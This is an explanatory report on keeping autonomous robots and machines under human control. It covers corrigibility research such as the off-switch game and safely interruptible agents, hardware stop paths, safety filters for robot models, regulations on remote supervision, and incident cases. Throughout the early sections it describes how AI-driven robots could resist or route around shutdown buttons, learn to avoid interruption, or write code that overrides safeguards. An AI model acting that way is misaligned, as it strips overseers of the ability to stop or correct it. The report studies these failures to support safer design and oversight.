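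Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to follow it. The robot is still uncertain about what the person wants, but every possibility it considers contains the same sign error. More evidence won't necessarily correct that error. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* gives the example of an AI convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream. When the user asks for chocolate, the AI may conclude that the user is embarrassed to like such a plain flavor.

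Carey then changes the robot so that it always obeys a shutdown command, whatever its objective. The person can now get an average of +0.9, because a working robot yields 1 and stopping a faulty one yields 0. But the losses return if the robot can find a course of action in which the button doesn't work. Rewarding the robot for shutting down, to make up for what it loses, is a fragile remedy. The robot may still avoid the button if doing so brings even a tiny gain, such as from using the button's parts for something else.

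Carey concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". This conclusion limits the off-switch result but doesn't refute it, because the result never covered a robot with a faulty objective. More recent proposals try to make a robot's acceptance of shutdown depend less on the rest of its objective. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a method that can be applied to any goal, and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the robot separate safety objectives, including keeping the switch working. Both methods would still have to run in software that may contain errors.

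### Learning that disregards interruptions

A robot may learn to avoid its stop button through trial and error, without any ability to reason about the button. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Work outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors and neglect the more important job, although the person only wanted to keep it dry.

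Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour and keeping it out of what the robot learns about its task. Whether this works depends on the learning method. With Q-learning, a standard method, the robot values a move by assuming that it will take the best available action next, so it would value going outside at 1 however often people interrupted. With Sarsa, the robot uses the action it actually takes next, even if an interruption forced that action, so it would arrive at 0.5. Orseau and Armstrong correct Sarsa by replacing that action with one the robot would have chosen for itself.

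They prove that, in the long run, such a robot learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again, so it learns neither to avoid the button nor to seek it. The proof for these two methods assumes that the robot can always return to any earlier situation, which isn't true of a robot that can crush a part or injure someone.

The proof also requires the button to fail sometimes. If every press worked from the start, the robot might never explore some situations enough to learn about them. The chance that a press takes effect therefore has to start below 100% and rise gradually. Under the slower of the two proposed schedules, with its constant set to the maximum, about 7% of presses would still have no effect after a million steps. That failure rate may be acceptable in a simulation, but not for an emergency stop on a real machine.

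Safe interruptibility also does not make the robot's objective correct or ensure that someone presses the button in time. It may make planned stops worse. If a factory shuts its robots down at 2 a.m. every night, they should put down their loads beforehand, but a robot that disregards interruptions has no reason to prepare. Orseau and Armstrong do not solve this problem. They are also unsure whether their approach extends to policy search, which many modern robot controllers use to learn. In policy search, the robot adjusts its behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each move.

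### A stop path outside the planner

The safest response to these problems is to keep the stop command out of the learned planner. The button, or the receiver for a remote stop, should act directly on the motors and brakes. The planner should be unable to delay the signal or change the settings of the circuit that carries it. NASA's single command for disabling Remote Agent followed the same principle. Carey recommends that shutdown depend on one small module that engineers can verify, so that shutdown still works if the rest of the software is wrong.

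Even with separate wiring, a mobile robot could drive out of range of the stop signal, which is a physical version of Carey's route around the button. A watchdog timer can address this by stopping the robot when it loses the signal, although the Wuhan outage showed the risk of many vehicles stopping in traffic. The robot must also be unable to rewire the circuit, which would be hard to ensure in a self-repairing system like NASA's lunar factory.

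Cutting the power isn't always safe. A two-legged robot may fall on someone, so it needs a simple separate controller that lowers it to the ground first. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the right response to a shutdown request depends on the circumstances. An engineer can account for some of these circumstances in advance when designing the stop path, for example by making a tunnel's smoke fans harder to switch off during a fire.

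A stop path outside the planner also provides only one of the five functions of a control layer. Commands that send a robot somewhere else or give it a new task usually have to go through the planner, which works out how to carry them out. The off-switch game is more relevant to these commands, because a robot that is too sure of its objective could accept every stop and still resist a change of plan.

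### Safety filters for robots run by learned models

Much of the recent work concerns vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a plain-language instruction directly into motor commands. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) says these models are often black boxes that lack the formal safety guarantees real workplaces require. One response is a safety filter, a separate program that checks each command before the robot carries it out.

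*Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) explains the usual design of a safety filter. Engineers define a quantity that shows whether the robot is safe, such as the distance from its gripper to the nearest obstacle minus a five-centimetre margin. If the model's next command would make this quantity negative, the filter replaces the command with the closest one that wouldn't. The filter works much like an interlock, and the model can't override it.

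These corrections can leave the arm in a position unlike any the model trained on, because nothing pushed the arm aside in the demonstrations it learned from. *Intervention-Robust VLA* tries to prevent this by training the model on more varied demonstrations. The model may also have to continue from an unfamiliar position when people restart a robot after a stop.

Other filters accept rules in ordinary language, which could let staff add a restriction without reprogramming the robot. *From Words to Safety* (2025) uses a model that interprets images and text to monitor a moving robot. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), a learned critic checks whether an action would break the rule. If it would, a second learned model trained for safety takes control. This is more flexible than a fixed distance, but the filter can misinterpret the rule or the scene, just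 as the main model can.

A filter may also share the main model's mistakes. The one in *Your Model Already Knows* has to distinguish the object the robot should pick up from the obstacles it should avoid. To save computing time, it does this using the main model's attention, the internal signals that show which parts of the image the model is using. If the model attends to a worker's hand instead of the tool beside it, the filter could classify the hand as the target and let the gripper close on it. With a stop button that cuts the motors, a worker could halt the robot even if neither program had recognised the hand.

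## What the law requires of machines without an operator

A stop path outside the planner helps only if someone can use it, and a manufacturer may leave it out unless a law requires it. By 2026, European and Californian regulators and the UN's shipping agency had accepted machines with nobody on board and nobody watching full time. Their rules differ on whether a person must be able to reach the machine, how quickly, and what that person must be able to do. Most of these rules had not taken full effect by October 2026, so there is little evidence of how well they work.

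### The EU's supervisory function

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for machines that companies sell or first use in the EU. It applies from 20 January 2027. The original text gave the date as 14 January, according to a list of corrections from IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company.

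The regulation includes rules for "autonomous mobile machinery", meaning mobile machines that can perform their essential safety functions "without permanent interaction of an operator". A driverless warehouse truck would normally count. A supervisor is responsible for overseeing the machine through a supervisory function, a remote device that receives information and alerts and can send limited orders. This oversight is defined as "remote non permanent surveillance", so the supervisor doesn't have to watch all the time.

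Under section 3.2.4 of the regulation's Annex III, the information the supervisor receives must give "a complete and accurate view" of how the machine is operating and moving and whether its position is safe. It must also alert the supervisor to any unforeseen or dangerous situation, present or imminent, that needs intervention. This standard is demanding because a machine can't send an alert about a danger that nothing has detected, as at Kanazawa.

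The supervisor may only stop or start the machine remotely, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. A robotaxi company's remote agents can also suggest a new path. To steer a warehouse truck around an obstacle and send it back to work, a company would probably need a remote driver, which is a separate role in the regulation. The machine's control system must also perform its safety functions by itself while it carries out a remote order, which should limit the harm from a mistaken command.

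The machine may accept the supervisor's orders only if its protective devices are working and the supervisor can see, directly or indirectly, the area where it moves and works. These conditions make sense for a remote start, since someone may be standing in front of the machine. But they cover all three actions, so read literally, they would prevent a supervisor from remotely stopping a truck whose obstacle sensor had failed. The drafters probably didn't intend this. A designer can avoid the problem by making the truck stop itself when the sensor fails.

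Under section 3.2.4, the machine "shall not be able to operate" if the supervisory function is not active. A lost connection would presumably count as inactive, which would make the rule work like a watchdog timer, though the section gives no time limit. Stopping when the connection drops would be more dangerous on a ring road than in a warehouse, but the regulation excludes most road vehicles, along with trains, ships and many farm tractors.

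Section 3.2.4 requires a supervisory function only "where relevant" and doesn't explain when that is. The manufacturer decides first, since it has to assess the machine's risks and list the safety requirements that apply. It might argue that a slow cart in a locked hall needs no remote supervisor. If the authorities accepted this, the cart could legally run without any remote link, though someone in the hall might still be able to stop it by hand. The argument would be much harder to make for a 50-tonne quarry truck.

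With or without a supervisor, a mobile machine must work in an enclosed zone, detect nearby people and obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment shows that both are needed. The section on mobile machines does not require a supervisory function for a robot arm fixed to the floor, even if the arm runs unattended.

The manufacturer must meet these requirements. A company that builds machines for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so an online grocer that made its own warehouse robots would have the same duties as a firm that sold them. If national authorities need the source code of safety software to check a machine, they can demand it from the manufacturer. A similar power would let Chinese investigators examine the software behind the Wuhan outage, but the EU rule does not require anyone to publish the findings of such an examination.

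### Article 14 and the exception for machinery

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to design systems that the act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as the risks and circumstances require, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it safely. A dangerous system that nobody could stop would be hard to reconcile with this article. But like the Machinery Regulation, Article 14 leaves room for judgement about what a particular system needs.

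The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

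The amendments also removed machinery from the direct scope of Article 14 by moving the Machinery Regulation to a part of the AI Act's annex for products that their own sector's rules mainly cover. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act, lists the few articles that still apply to those products, and Article 14 is not among them.

The European Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. They have to reflect the "relevant requirements" of the part of the AI Act that contains Article 14, so machinery makers will probably face some version of that article. For about a year and a half before then, the requirement for a supervisory function will apply to machinery without an equivalent of Article 14.

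Industry had lobbied for the change. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal May 2026* (2026) reports that the engineering company Siemens and the chip-equipment maker ASML were among those that objected to having to follow both laws, and that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, personally pushed for the exemption. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* by EUROGIP, a French occupational risk body, a manufacturer should in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

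*AI Omnibus deal*, by the digital rights network EDRi, criticises moving AI in machinery from the AI Act's common rules to sector rules. Whether this weakens protections for human oversight depends on what the Commission writes. The Machinery Regulation is stricter than Article 14 in one respect, since a mobile machine that needs a supervisory function must not run without it. Article 14 is broader because it can also cover fixed machines and deals with people's ability to understand the system as well as to stop it.

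### California's deadlines for driverless cars

California has the most specific rules on how fast a person must respond. *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (Holland & Knight, Legal 500, 2026) describes the rules in force since 1 July 2026 and a new state law, SB 1246.

Under the July rules, a company with driverless cars must keep a dedicated phone line for the emergency services, and a remote human operator must answer within 30 seconds. Each car needs a two-way voice link so that officials beside it can talk to an operator. Officials can also send an electronic message that marks off an emergency area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it.

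These deadlines address failures like the one during the San Francisco blackout, when city dispatchers waited on hold for up to 53 minutes. But an operator who picks up the phone in 30 seconds may still be unable to move the car. The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction to the cars, and a car that has stalled or lost its connection can't follow it.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1246 on 30 September 2026, and most of its requirements take effect on 1 July 2028. The law keeps the existing deadlines and also requires a company to send a local technician immediately when one of its cars has broken down, is blocking traffic or has crashed. The technician must be able to drive the car away by hand or tow it. Police, firefighters or a 911 centre can also request a technician. If a whole fleet fails, the company must tell the affected cities where its cars are and what state they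 are in, and send technicians to any cars it can't recover remotely.

If a car blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, a city or county can sue for up to $10,000 per vehicle. In the San Francisco blackout, people had to retrieve at most 63 Waymos. Even if every one had blocked an emergency crew for that long, the penalties would have totaled at most $630,000. A large company could probably afford this, so the technicians may matter more than the penalties.

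SB 1246 may do less about shortages of remote staff. According to Legal 500's summary, companies must have enough communications capacity for "the maximum number of concurrent remote assistance or teleoperation sessions". A company with 70 agents, each helping one car at a time, can have at most 70 sessions, so it might meet the requirement with connections for 70 cars even if 300 more were waiting. The state could read the requirement more strictly and make companies plan for the largest number of cars likely to need help at once.

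Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. This rule may not cover Waymo's agents in the Philippines, because they advise its cars without driving them.

Companies will have to give the state quarterly records of breakdowns, blocked roads, crashes and technicians' response times, and the state will publish summary figures for each company. The records that Legal 500 lists do not include how often cars send requests for help to remote staff, a figure that seven companies refused to give Senator Markey.

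Unions, emergency workers and local governments supported SB 1246. Developers of driverless cars did not actively support it, though in Legal 500's view amendments met at least some of their concerns. Legal 500 does not specify the concerns.

EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas will also require licences and emergency response plans, after robotaxis there blocked emergency crews.

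### US federal policy and China's draft standard

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, wrote to developers of driverless cars on 8 July 2026. It had found "a clear pattern of driverless AVs interfering with law enforcement and other first responders", including by driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances. NHTSA told the developers to prioritize fixing this and warned that it would use its enforcement powers against those that failed to deal with serious safety problems.

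The letter is a warning under existing law, and Legal 500 mentions no deadline for answering a call or moving a car. The US Department of Transportation followed it in September with a national strategy, in which it creates no binding duties but promises a first step towards performance standards for automated driving. Congressman Kevin Mullin's bill would go further by requiring a 24-hour emergency hotline and a federal rule on how driverless cars must support emergency crews. Legal 500 considers the bill unlikely to advance in the current Congress, though lawmakers could add it to a later transport law.

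*US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard* (Huang, 2026) reports that federal regulators may also drop the requirement for a steering wheel in fully driverless vehicles. Suppliers told Huang that the regulatory changes in the US and China could speed up the spread of robotaxis. But dropping the requirement could also remove one way of controlling a stranded car. The police officer who drove a Waymo out of the way during the Austin shooting needed a steering wheel. Without one, a technician would have to tow the car or use some other manual control, and an officer on the scene might not be able to do either.

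China is preparing a mandatory national safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. According to Huang, it was still going through the approval process in mid-July 2026. It is probably the draft standard that 凤凰网 described that month, which would require cars to handle a lost connection by themselves. If so, China would regulate how the car behaves when nobody can reach it, whereas California's rules mostly concern the people who must respond. The two approaches work well together, since a car that can leave a busy road by itself gives the technician more time to arrive.

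### A human master for every ship

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026. The full text appears in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026). The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. The country that registers a ship applies the code if it decides that existing rules are impractical or insufficient for the ship's autonomous or remote functions. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the agency plans to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032.

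An earlier IMO review sorted ships into four degrees of autonomy, from crewed ships with some automated processes to fully autonomous ones. The new code instead defines "modes of operation" for individual functions. Each function may be autonomous or remotely operated, with or without people on board, and the mode can change during a voyage. A ship might navigate by itself in open water and switch to a remote operator near a harbour. Classifying each function is more useful than giving the ship one overall level, because a ship can have a highly automated engine room and still need a person to steer.

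Under the code, every ship should have a human master who is responsible for it "regardless of the mode of operation" and has "the means to intervene when necessary". The master may be on land. Software may supervise some of the ship's functions, but it can't replace the master. Of all these rules, the code comes closest to a general principle that somebody must be able to intervene in a machine's operation. It is only a recommendation for now, so its provisions use "should".

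Under the code, the master and operators should also get "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and take control, so that they can use their powers in practice. The ICRC sets much the same conditions for on-the-loop supervision. However, the code doesn't specify how many minutes count as "ample time", and the number would differ greatly between the open ocean and a crowded strait.

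A master on land can't intervene when the connection fails, so the ship needs a plan it can carry out alone. If it can no longer operate within its approved limits, it should enter a "fallback state" that its designers have defined and tested. This state should not create an intolerable risk. A ship may need several independent fallback states, and having them helps with the choice between stopping and moving that the Cruise and Wuhan cases raised. Designers should also consider events that could affect several systems at once, which would include many common-cause failures.

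The IMO code covers staffing more directly than California's rules do. The country where a ship is registered should approve a minimum number of staff for each ship that a remote centre operates, allowing for emergencies and fallback states as well as normal voyages. A centre that runs several ships also needs an approved plan for dividing its staff's time among them. If countries applied this strictly, a company could not base its staffing only on periods when nothing goes wrong.

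The code gives the master operational responsibility for the ship but leaves legal liability for accidents unresolved, according to the legal analysis *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*. If a software fault sends a ship into a pier, the master, the shipping company and the software developer could blame one another.

### The rules side by side

The last column of the table shows who is responsible for breaches of each rule. Other laws usually govern compensation for injured people.

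| Rule | Who must be reachable | How fast | With what powers | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation, from January 2027 | A remote supervisor of a mobile machine, "where relevant" | No time limit, but the machine must not run without the supervisory function | Stop, start, move to a safe position | Manufacturer |
| AI Act, Article 14, from December 2027 or August 2028 | A person who oversees a high-risk system | No time limit | Override the system and stop it | Provider of the system |
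| California rules, since July 2026 | A remote human operator | 30 seconds to answer the phone, two minutes to direct cars away | Talk to emergency crews, direct cars out of an area | Company with the permit |
| SB 1246, from July 2028 | A remote operator and a local technician | As above, with technicians sent immediately | Also drive the car away by hand or tow it | Company with the permit, up to $10,000 per vehicle |
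| NHTSA letter, July 2026 | Nobody specified | No deadline | None specified | Developers, under existing law |
| China's standard, in approval in July 2026 | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| IMO code, voluntary since July 2026 | A human master, on board or on land | "Ample time" to take control | Intervene and override | Unresolved |

### What remains unregulated

None of these rules sets a maximum number of robots per person. A fixed ratio would be crude, but regulators could require a company to show that its staff can cope when hundreds of robots need help at once. The IMO code, which is voluntary, comes closest to this.

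The United States also has no binding minimum standard for where a driverless car may stop when it can't continue. California can penalise a company after its car blocks a fire engine for half an hour, but the penalty does not ensure that the car stops in a better place. Bryant Walker Smith has proposed a minimum standard that would address this, and federal regulators could include one in their planned performance standards.

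Public authorities have little power to give privately owned robots a different task. California's emergency-area messages are a limited exception, since they let officials clear a street without the company's prior agreement. The EU's supervisory function works through a supervisor and doesn't let fire crews or a city give the machines orders directly. A city that needed an automated port for relief ships would have no direct way to redirect the cranes.

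## What the cases show about the arguments for and against human control

Most of the new rules for unattended machines assume that somebody should be able to reach the machines. The record of real systems can help test that assumption. Where nobody has published how long a safe state lasts, the table gives a rough estimate based on the events.

| System | People exposed | Safe state | How long it lasts | Who can intervene, and how fast | What failed |
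|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced robot cells | Technicians who go inside | Power off, load held | Until morning or longer | Operators at home, within hours | Robots struck workers, often during maintenance |
| Ocado's Andover warehouse | Staff, firefighters, neighbours | Robots and chargers off, no fire | Indefinitely, unless a fire starts | Staff on site, who noticed after 34 minutes | Detectors missed the fire, and staff switched off the sprinklers |
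| Kanazawa Seaside Line | Passengers | Train stopped, other trains held back | An hour or two | Dispatchers in seconds once they know, station staff in three minutes | A broken wire sent a train the wrong way and disabled a safeguard |
| Rio Tinto's ore trains | Track workers, drivers at crossings | Train stopped | Days, though it blocks the line | Controllers in seconds, repair crews much later | A train hit a broken-down train, for disputed reasons |
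| Waymo in San Francisco | Passengers, other road users | Parked out of traffic | Hours at the kerb, a minute or two in an intersection | Remote agents, normally in seconds but in minutes during the blackout | Too many cars asked for help at once |
| Apollo Go in Wuhan | Passengers, other road users | Parked out of traffic | Hours at the roadside, minutes on a ring road | Staff and police, after about two hours in one case | About 100 cars stopped, and Baidu has not explained why |
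| Cruise in San Francisco | Pedestrians, other road users | Standing still after a collision | Until rescuers arrive, if traffic is slow | Remote staff, within five seconds | Software misjudged where a woman was and drove on |
| Mars Global Surveyor | Nobody | Steady power and temperature, radio contact | About two weeks, the usual design goal | Controllers, with 25 minutes for a question and answer | A mistaken update and a faulty emergency response |
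| Voyager 2 | Nobody | Low power use, antenna towards Earth | Months | Controllers, with 37 hours for a command and its result | A mistaken command turned the antenna away |

All nine cases involved a human control layer of some kind, and people did most of the recovery work, so the cases can't directly show what happens without one. They also can't show how often unattended systems fail, because accidents get far more investigation than uneventful operation.

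The systems differ most in how long they can stay in a safe state compared with how long help takes to arrive. By that measure, Voyager 2 in interstellar space was better placed than a robotaxi on a ring road. Distance from people is therefore a poor guide to risk unless we also know how long the machine can safely wait.

### The argument for an indispensable human layer

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that risks to people grow as they hand more control to an AI agent. They rank agents by how much of a program's operation depends on a machine-learning model. The robot examples in the table are not from the paper and were added to illustrate its levels.

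| Level | What the model decides | What people still control | A robot example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything the program does | A camera model labels photos for a technician |
| Router | Which of several set paths to take | How each path works | A sorting arm sends a part to one of two bins |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what settings | Which functions the program can run | An arm chooses a gripper and how hard to squeeze |
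| Multi-step agent | What to do next, and whether to continue | Which functions exist | A warehouse robot plans a series of pickups |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing | A robot writes and installs its own control program |

Mitchell and colleagues oppose only the highest of five levels of agent autonomy, at which an agent writes its own code. At the other four, developers control the code that an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can start processes that its developers did not foresee and their safeguards therefore do not cover. It might also override a safeguard or combine individually harmless steps into something dangerous. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit in full autonomy and call for reliable systems that let people override agents.

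Their evidence is a review of research, product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports. It gives good reasons to expect more risk at higher levels of autonomy, but it doesn't measure how often agents at each level cause harm. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. This is a good argument for independent checks, though those computers were far less autonomous than agents that write their own code.

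The scale is a poor measure of danger for robots, because it ranks software by its freedom to invent new behaviour and doesn't account for how much damage the machine can do. The Kanazawa train followed fixed rules and would rank at or below the bottom of the scale, yet 17 passengers were hurt. Robotaxis would probably count as multi-step agents, since they plan their own driving but don't rewrite their software during a trip. None of the nine systems appears to reach the level that Mitchell and colleagues want to prohibit.

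Robots also have physical limits that new code can't remove. An arm can't reach beyond its own length, and it stops when someone cuts the power to its motors. But halting a robot can hurt someone, which is rarely true of a program that writes emails, so a robot's override has to do more than end the program. The warning about self-written code applies best to machines that could rebuild their own stop circuits, such as NASA's proposed lunar factory.

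Another argument for human control concerns responsibility. Liu and Xu draw on the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who set two conditions for what they call meaningful human control. The mechanism that produces an action must respond to the reasons for and against that action, and someone must answer for the mechanism. Liu and Xu argue that if people give up control completely, responsibility becomes too unclear to enforce.

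But the law can hold someone responsible for a machine that nobody supervises. Fagan argues that ordinary property rules could assign an owner to software that runs without oversight. The creator would usually own the software if people could trace it to them. Otherwise, the first person to take control of it could become the owner, and governments could pay a bounty to encourage this. An owner who can pay for damage may still be unable to stop the machine causing it, so holding owners accountable after an accident does not remove the need for a reliable way to stop the machine.

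A control layer does not ensure accountability either. Apollo Go's operator is publicly known, and passengers could call remote staff, but the public still doesn't know why the cars stopped. Finding out who was at fault requires records of what the machine did and an owner or authority willing to release them.

### The argument against relying on people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people make poor backups for machines that rarely fail. The paper is mainly about industrial process plants, where designers often automated a job because they considered the operator unreliable, then left the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator usually had to watch for faults and take over when one occurred.

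Taking over gets harder as the automation improves. Operators' physical skills fade without practice, and they may then overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth. They also have to understand what the plant is doing. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A remote agent who has just connected to a robotaxi has only seconds. The first people to monitor automated plants could draw on years of running them manually, but their successors would never have that experience.

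People also struggle to monitor automated systems. Drawing on laboratory studies, Bainbridge writes that even a motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't keep them attentive, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. If the computer also decides faster and uses more information than a person can, the person can't check its decisions as it makes them, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task".

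The half-hour limit is less certain than she suggests. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts only four studies of the problem in real workplaces. In one, radar operators' performance fell after 30 minutes of searching for submarines and after 45 minutes of searching for aircraft. Another found no decline among 16 radar operators. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* discusses the objection that the artificial design of laboratory tasks causes the decline, but cites studies of automated driving and military monitoring as evidence that it also happens outside the laboratory.

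People can react more slowly after waiting even a short time. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) had 12 people supervise a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes. Participants had to respond to changes that came 8 to 92 seconds apart, and they reacted more slowly after longer gaps. The sample was small, but the gaps were also much shorter than the hours someone supervising a reliable robot may wait.

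People can also fail while paying attention. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students. Each judged 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system that they believed was 96% accurate. The advice was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, then for 60%, 50% and finally none.

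The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of them had to answer before seeing the AI's advice and could then change their answer. This group's first answers did not get significantly worse, so the bad advice seems to have made their final answers worse. Answering first didn't protect them, as they scored 52% in the last block, against 65% for those who saw the advice first. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants reported noticing that the system had got worse, and 18 did so when asked directly.

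The results don't favour removing people altogether. Participants did worse than the AI in the first block, when it was right 90% of the time, but they got 58% right in the last block, when it got everything wrong. Schlicker and colleagues also mismatched the sounds and pictures in the last block, so the bad advice may not have caused all of the final drop.

Experience may help people resist wrong advice from a machine, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with simulated AI advice. When the advice was wrong, very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, and inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

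*Automation Expectation Mismatch* reports a driving experiment that is closer to the case of robots. On a test track, 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes, after which the vehicle ahead changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. The researchers had explained the system's limits, and reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object, apparently because they didn't realise in time that they had to act.

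*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that a weak human check can be worse than an obvious lack of one. Green reviewed 41 policies on government algorithms, such as the risk scores that some American judges use. Most evidence suggested that people could not provide the oversight these policies called for. They often accepted bad advice from algorithms and overruled good advice. London police using live facial recognition, for example, judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

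The promise of human oversight can make a flawed system seem acceptable. Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use a risk score despite concerns about errors and bias, provided they kept their own discretion. Green thinks the court should have examined more closely whether the score was good enough to use.

Oversight can also shift blame onto whoever is nearest to the mistake. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigation, even though the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

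Robot companies could use remote staff in the same way. A company can tell regulators that people are ready to help its cars without showing that it has enough staff, and blame a single agent when the arrangement fails. However, Green studied people who judge individual decisions, like the Waymo agent who was asked about the school bus. His findings are weak evidence about a worker who presses a stop button because a robot is about to hit someone.

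Green wants agencies to publish evidence that the proposed oversight works and to get public approval before they use an algorithm. He doesn't want governments to simply drop oversight, but he accepts that a trustworthy algorithm can make decisions mostly or entirely alone when those decisions need little discretion. An interlock that cuts the power when a door opens would easily qualify.

### Watching and being able to intervene

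The two sides often argue about different claims. One is that people should watch a machine continuously, and the other is that they should be able to intervene when necessary. The operators of an unattended lathe can intervene without watching it. The dispatchers at Kanazawa were watching but couldn't prevent the crash.

| Argument | Should people watch continuously? | Should people be able to intervene? |
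|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues on self-written code | Gives only weak support, since a watcher may not recognise new behaviour in time | Supports it, most clearly for machines that can change themselves |
| Accountability | Doesn't require it | Supports it where harm could continue, along with records and a known owner |
| Bainbridge on attention and skill | Counts strongly against relying on it | Counts against takeovers within seconds, but not against slower help |
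| Experiments on heart sounds and driving | Count against relying on it | Show that access is of little use if people don't realise they should act |
| Green on oversight policies | Counts against accepting it without evidence | Has little bearing on stopping, redirecting or repairing a machine |
| Shared failures among machine supervisors | Supports it if the person has independent information | Has little bearing |
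| The off-switch game | Has little bearing | Counts against deferring to people who err too often, but not against having a stop control |

The case against having people watch robots continuously is much stronger than the case against letting them intervene. Bainbridge herself concludes that people working without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers", which fits the recovery of Voyager 2. But time alone doesn't prevent mistakes. The controllers of Mars Global Surveyor were not rushing when they sent the update that led to its loss.

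That loss and the sprinkler shutdown at Andover are better evidence against letting people intervene, because people used their access to do harm. An attacker could also misuse a remote link. These risks are good reasons to restrict which safeguards people can change and to check their commands, but weaker reasons to remove access altogether, since someone still has to deal with faults the designers missed.

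### A machine that might need no control layer

The best candidate for a machine that could do without a control layer is small, weak and shut in. Imagine a robot the size of a matchbox that stirs harmless samples inside a sealed laboratory box until its battery runs out. Nobody can see inside, send it a command or open the box while it runs. To be safe on those terms, it would have to meet several conditions:

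- The box contains the worst possible failure, including the release of all the energy and materials inside.
- The energy supply is fixed, and the robot can't recharge.
- Nobody's safety depends on the robot continuing to work.
- Nobody has to open the box to repair it, and people can safely throw it away once it has run down.
- The robot's task, software and parts stay as they were when its designers assessed them.
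- The surroundings stay within what the designers assumed, and there are too few such robots for small risks to add up.

The first condition is harder to meet than it looks. If the robot weighs 50 grams and moves at 10 centimetres per second, its energy of motion is

½ × 0.05 × 0.1² = 0.00025 joules

A one-watt-hour battery holds 3,600 joules, more than 14 million times as much. The robot couldn't bruise anyone, but its battery might start a fire, so the designers would need a box that doesn't burn or a power source that can't ignite it.

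A robot that met all these conditions could be safe without a human control layer, so the claim that every robot system needs one is too broad. The exception covers very little industrial work, however. A fenced factory cell does not qualify, because it draws power from the mains and technicians have to go inside. A landmine is small and enclosed and needs no repairs, but it fails the first condition because it is designed to injure people outside its case.

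The exception also fits Bainbridge's advice to shut a process down automatically when this is simple and cheap. The matchbox robot needs no shutdown system because it stops when its battery runs out. For a process that can fail within seconds, she insists on a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the process. A supervisor with a stop button would not change this, because the person would act too late.

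Success could take the matchbox robot out of the exempt class. Suppose each box has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a fire in a year. With one box, people could reasonably ignore the risk. With a million, and assuming the fires are independent, the chance of at least one fire a year is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

A shared defect would be worse, because many boxes could fail together. The maker would then have to find and stop them, which requires a control layer.

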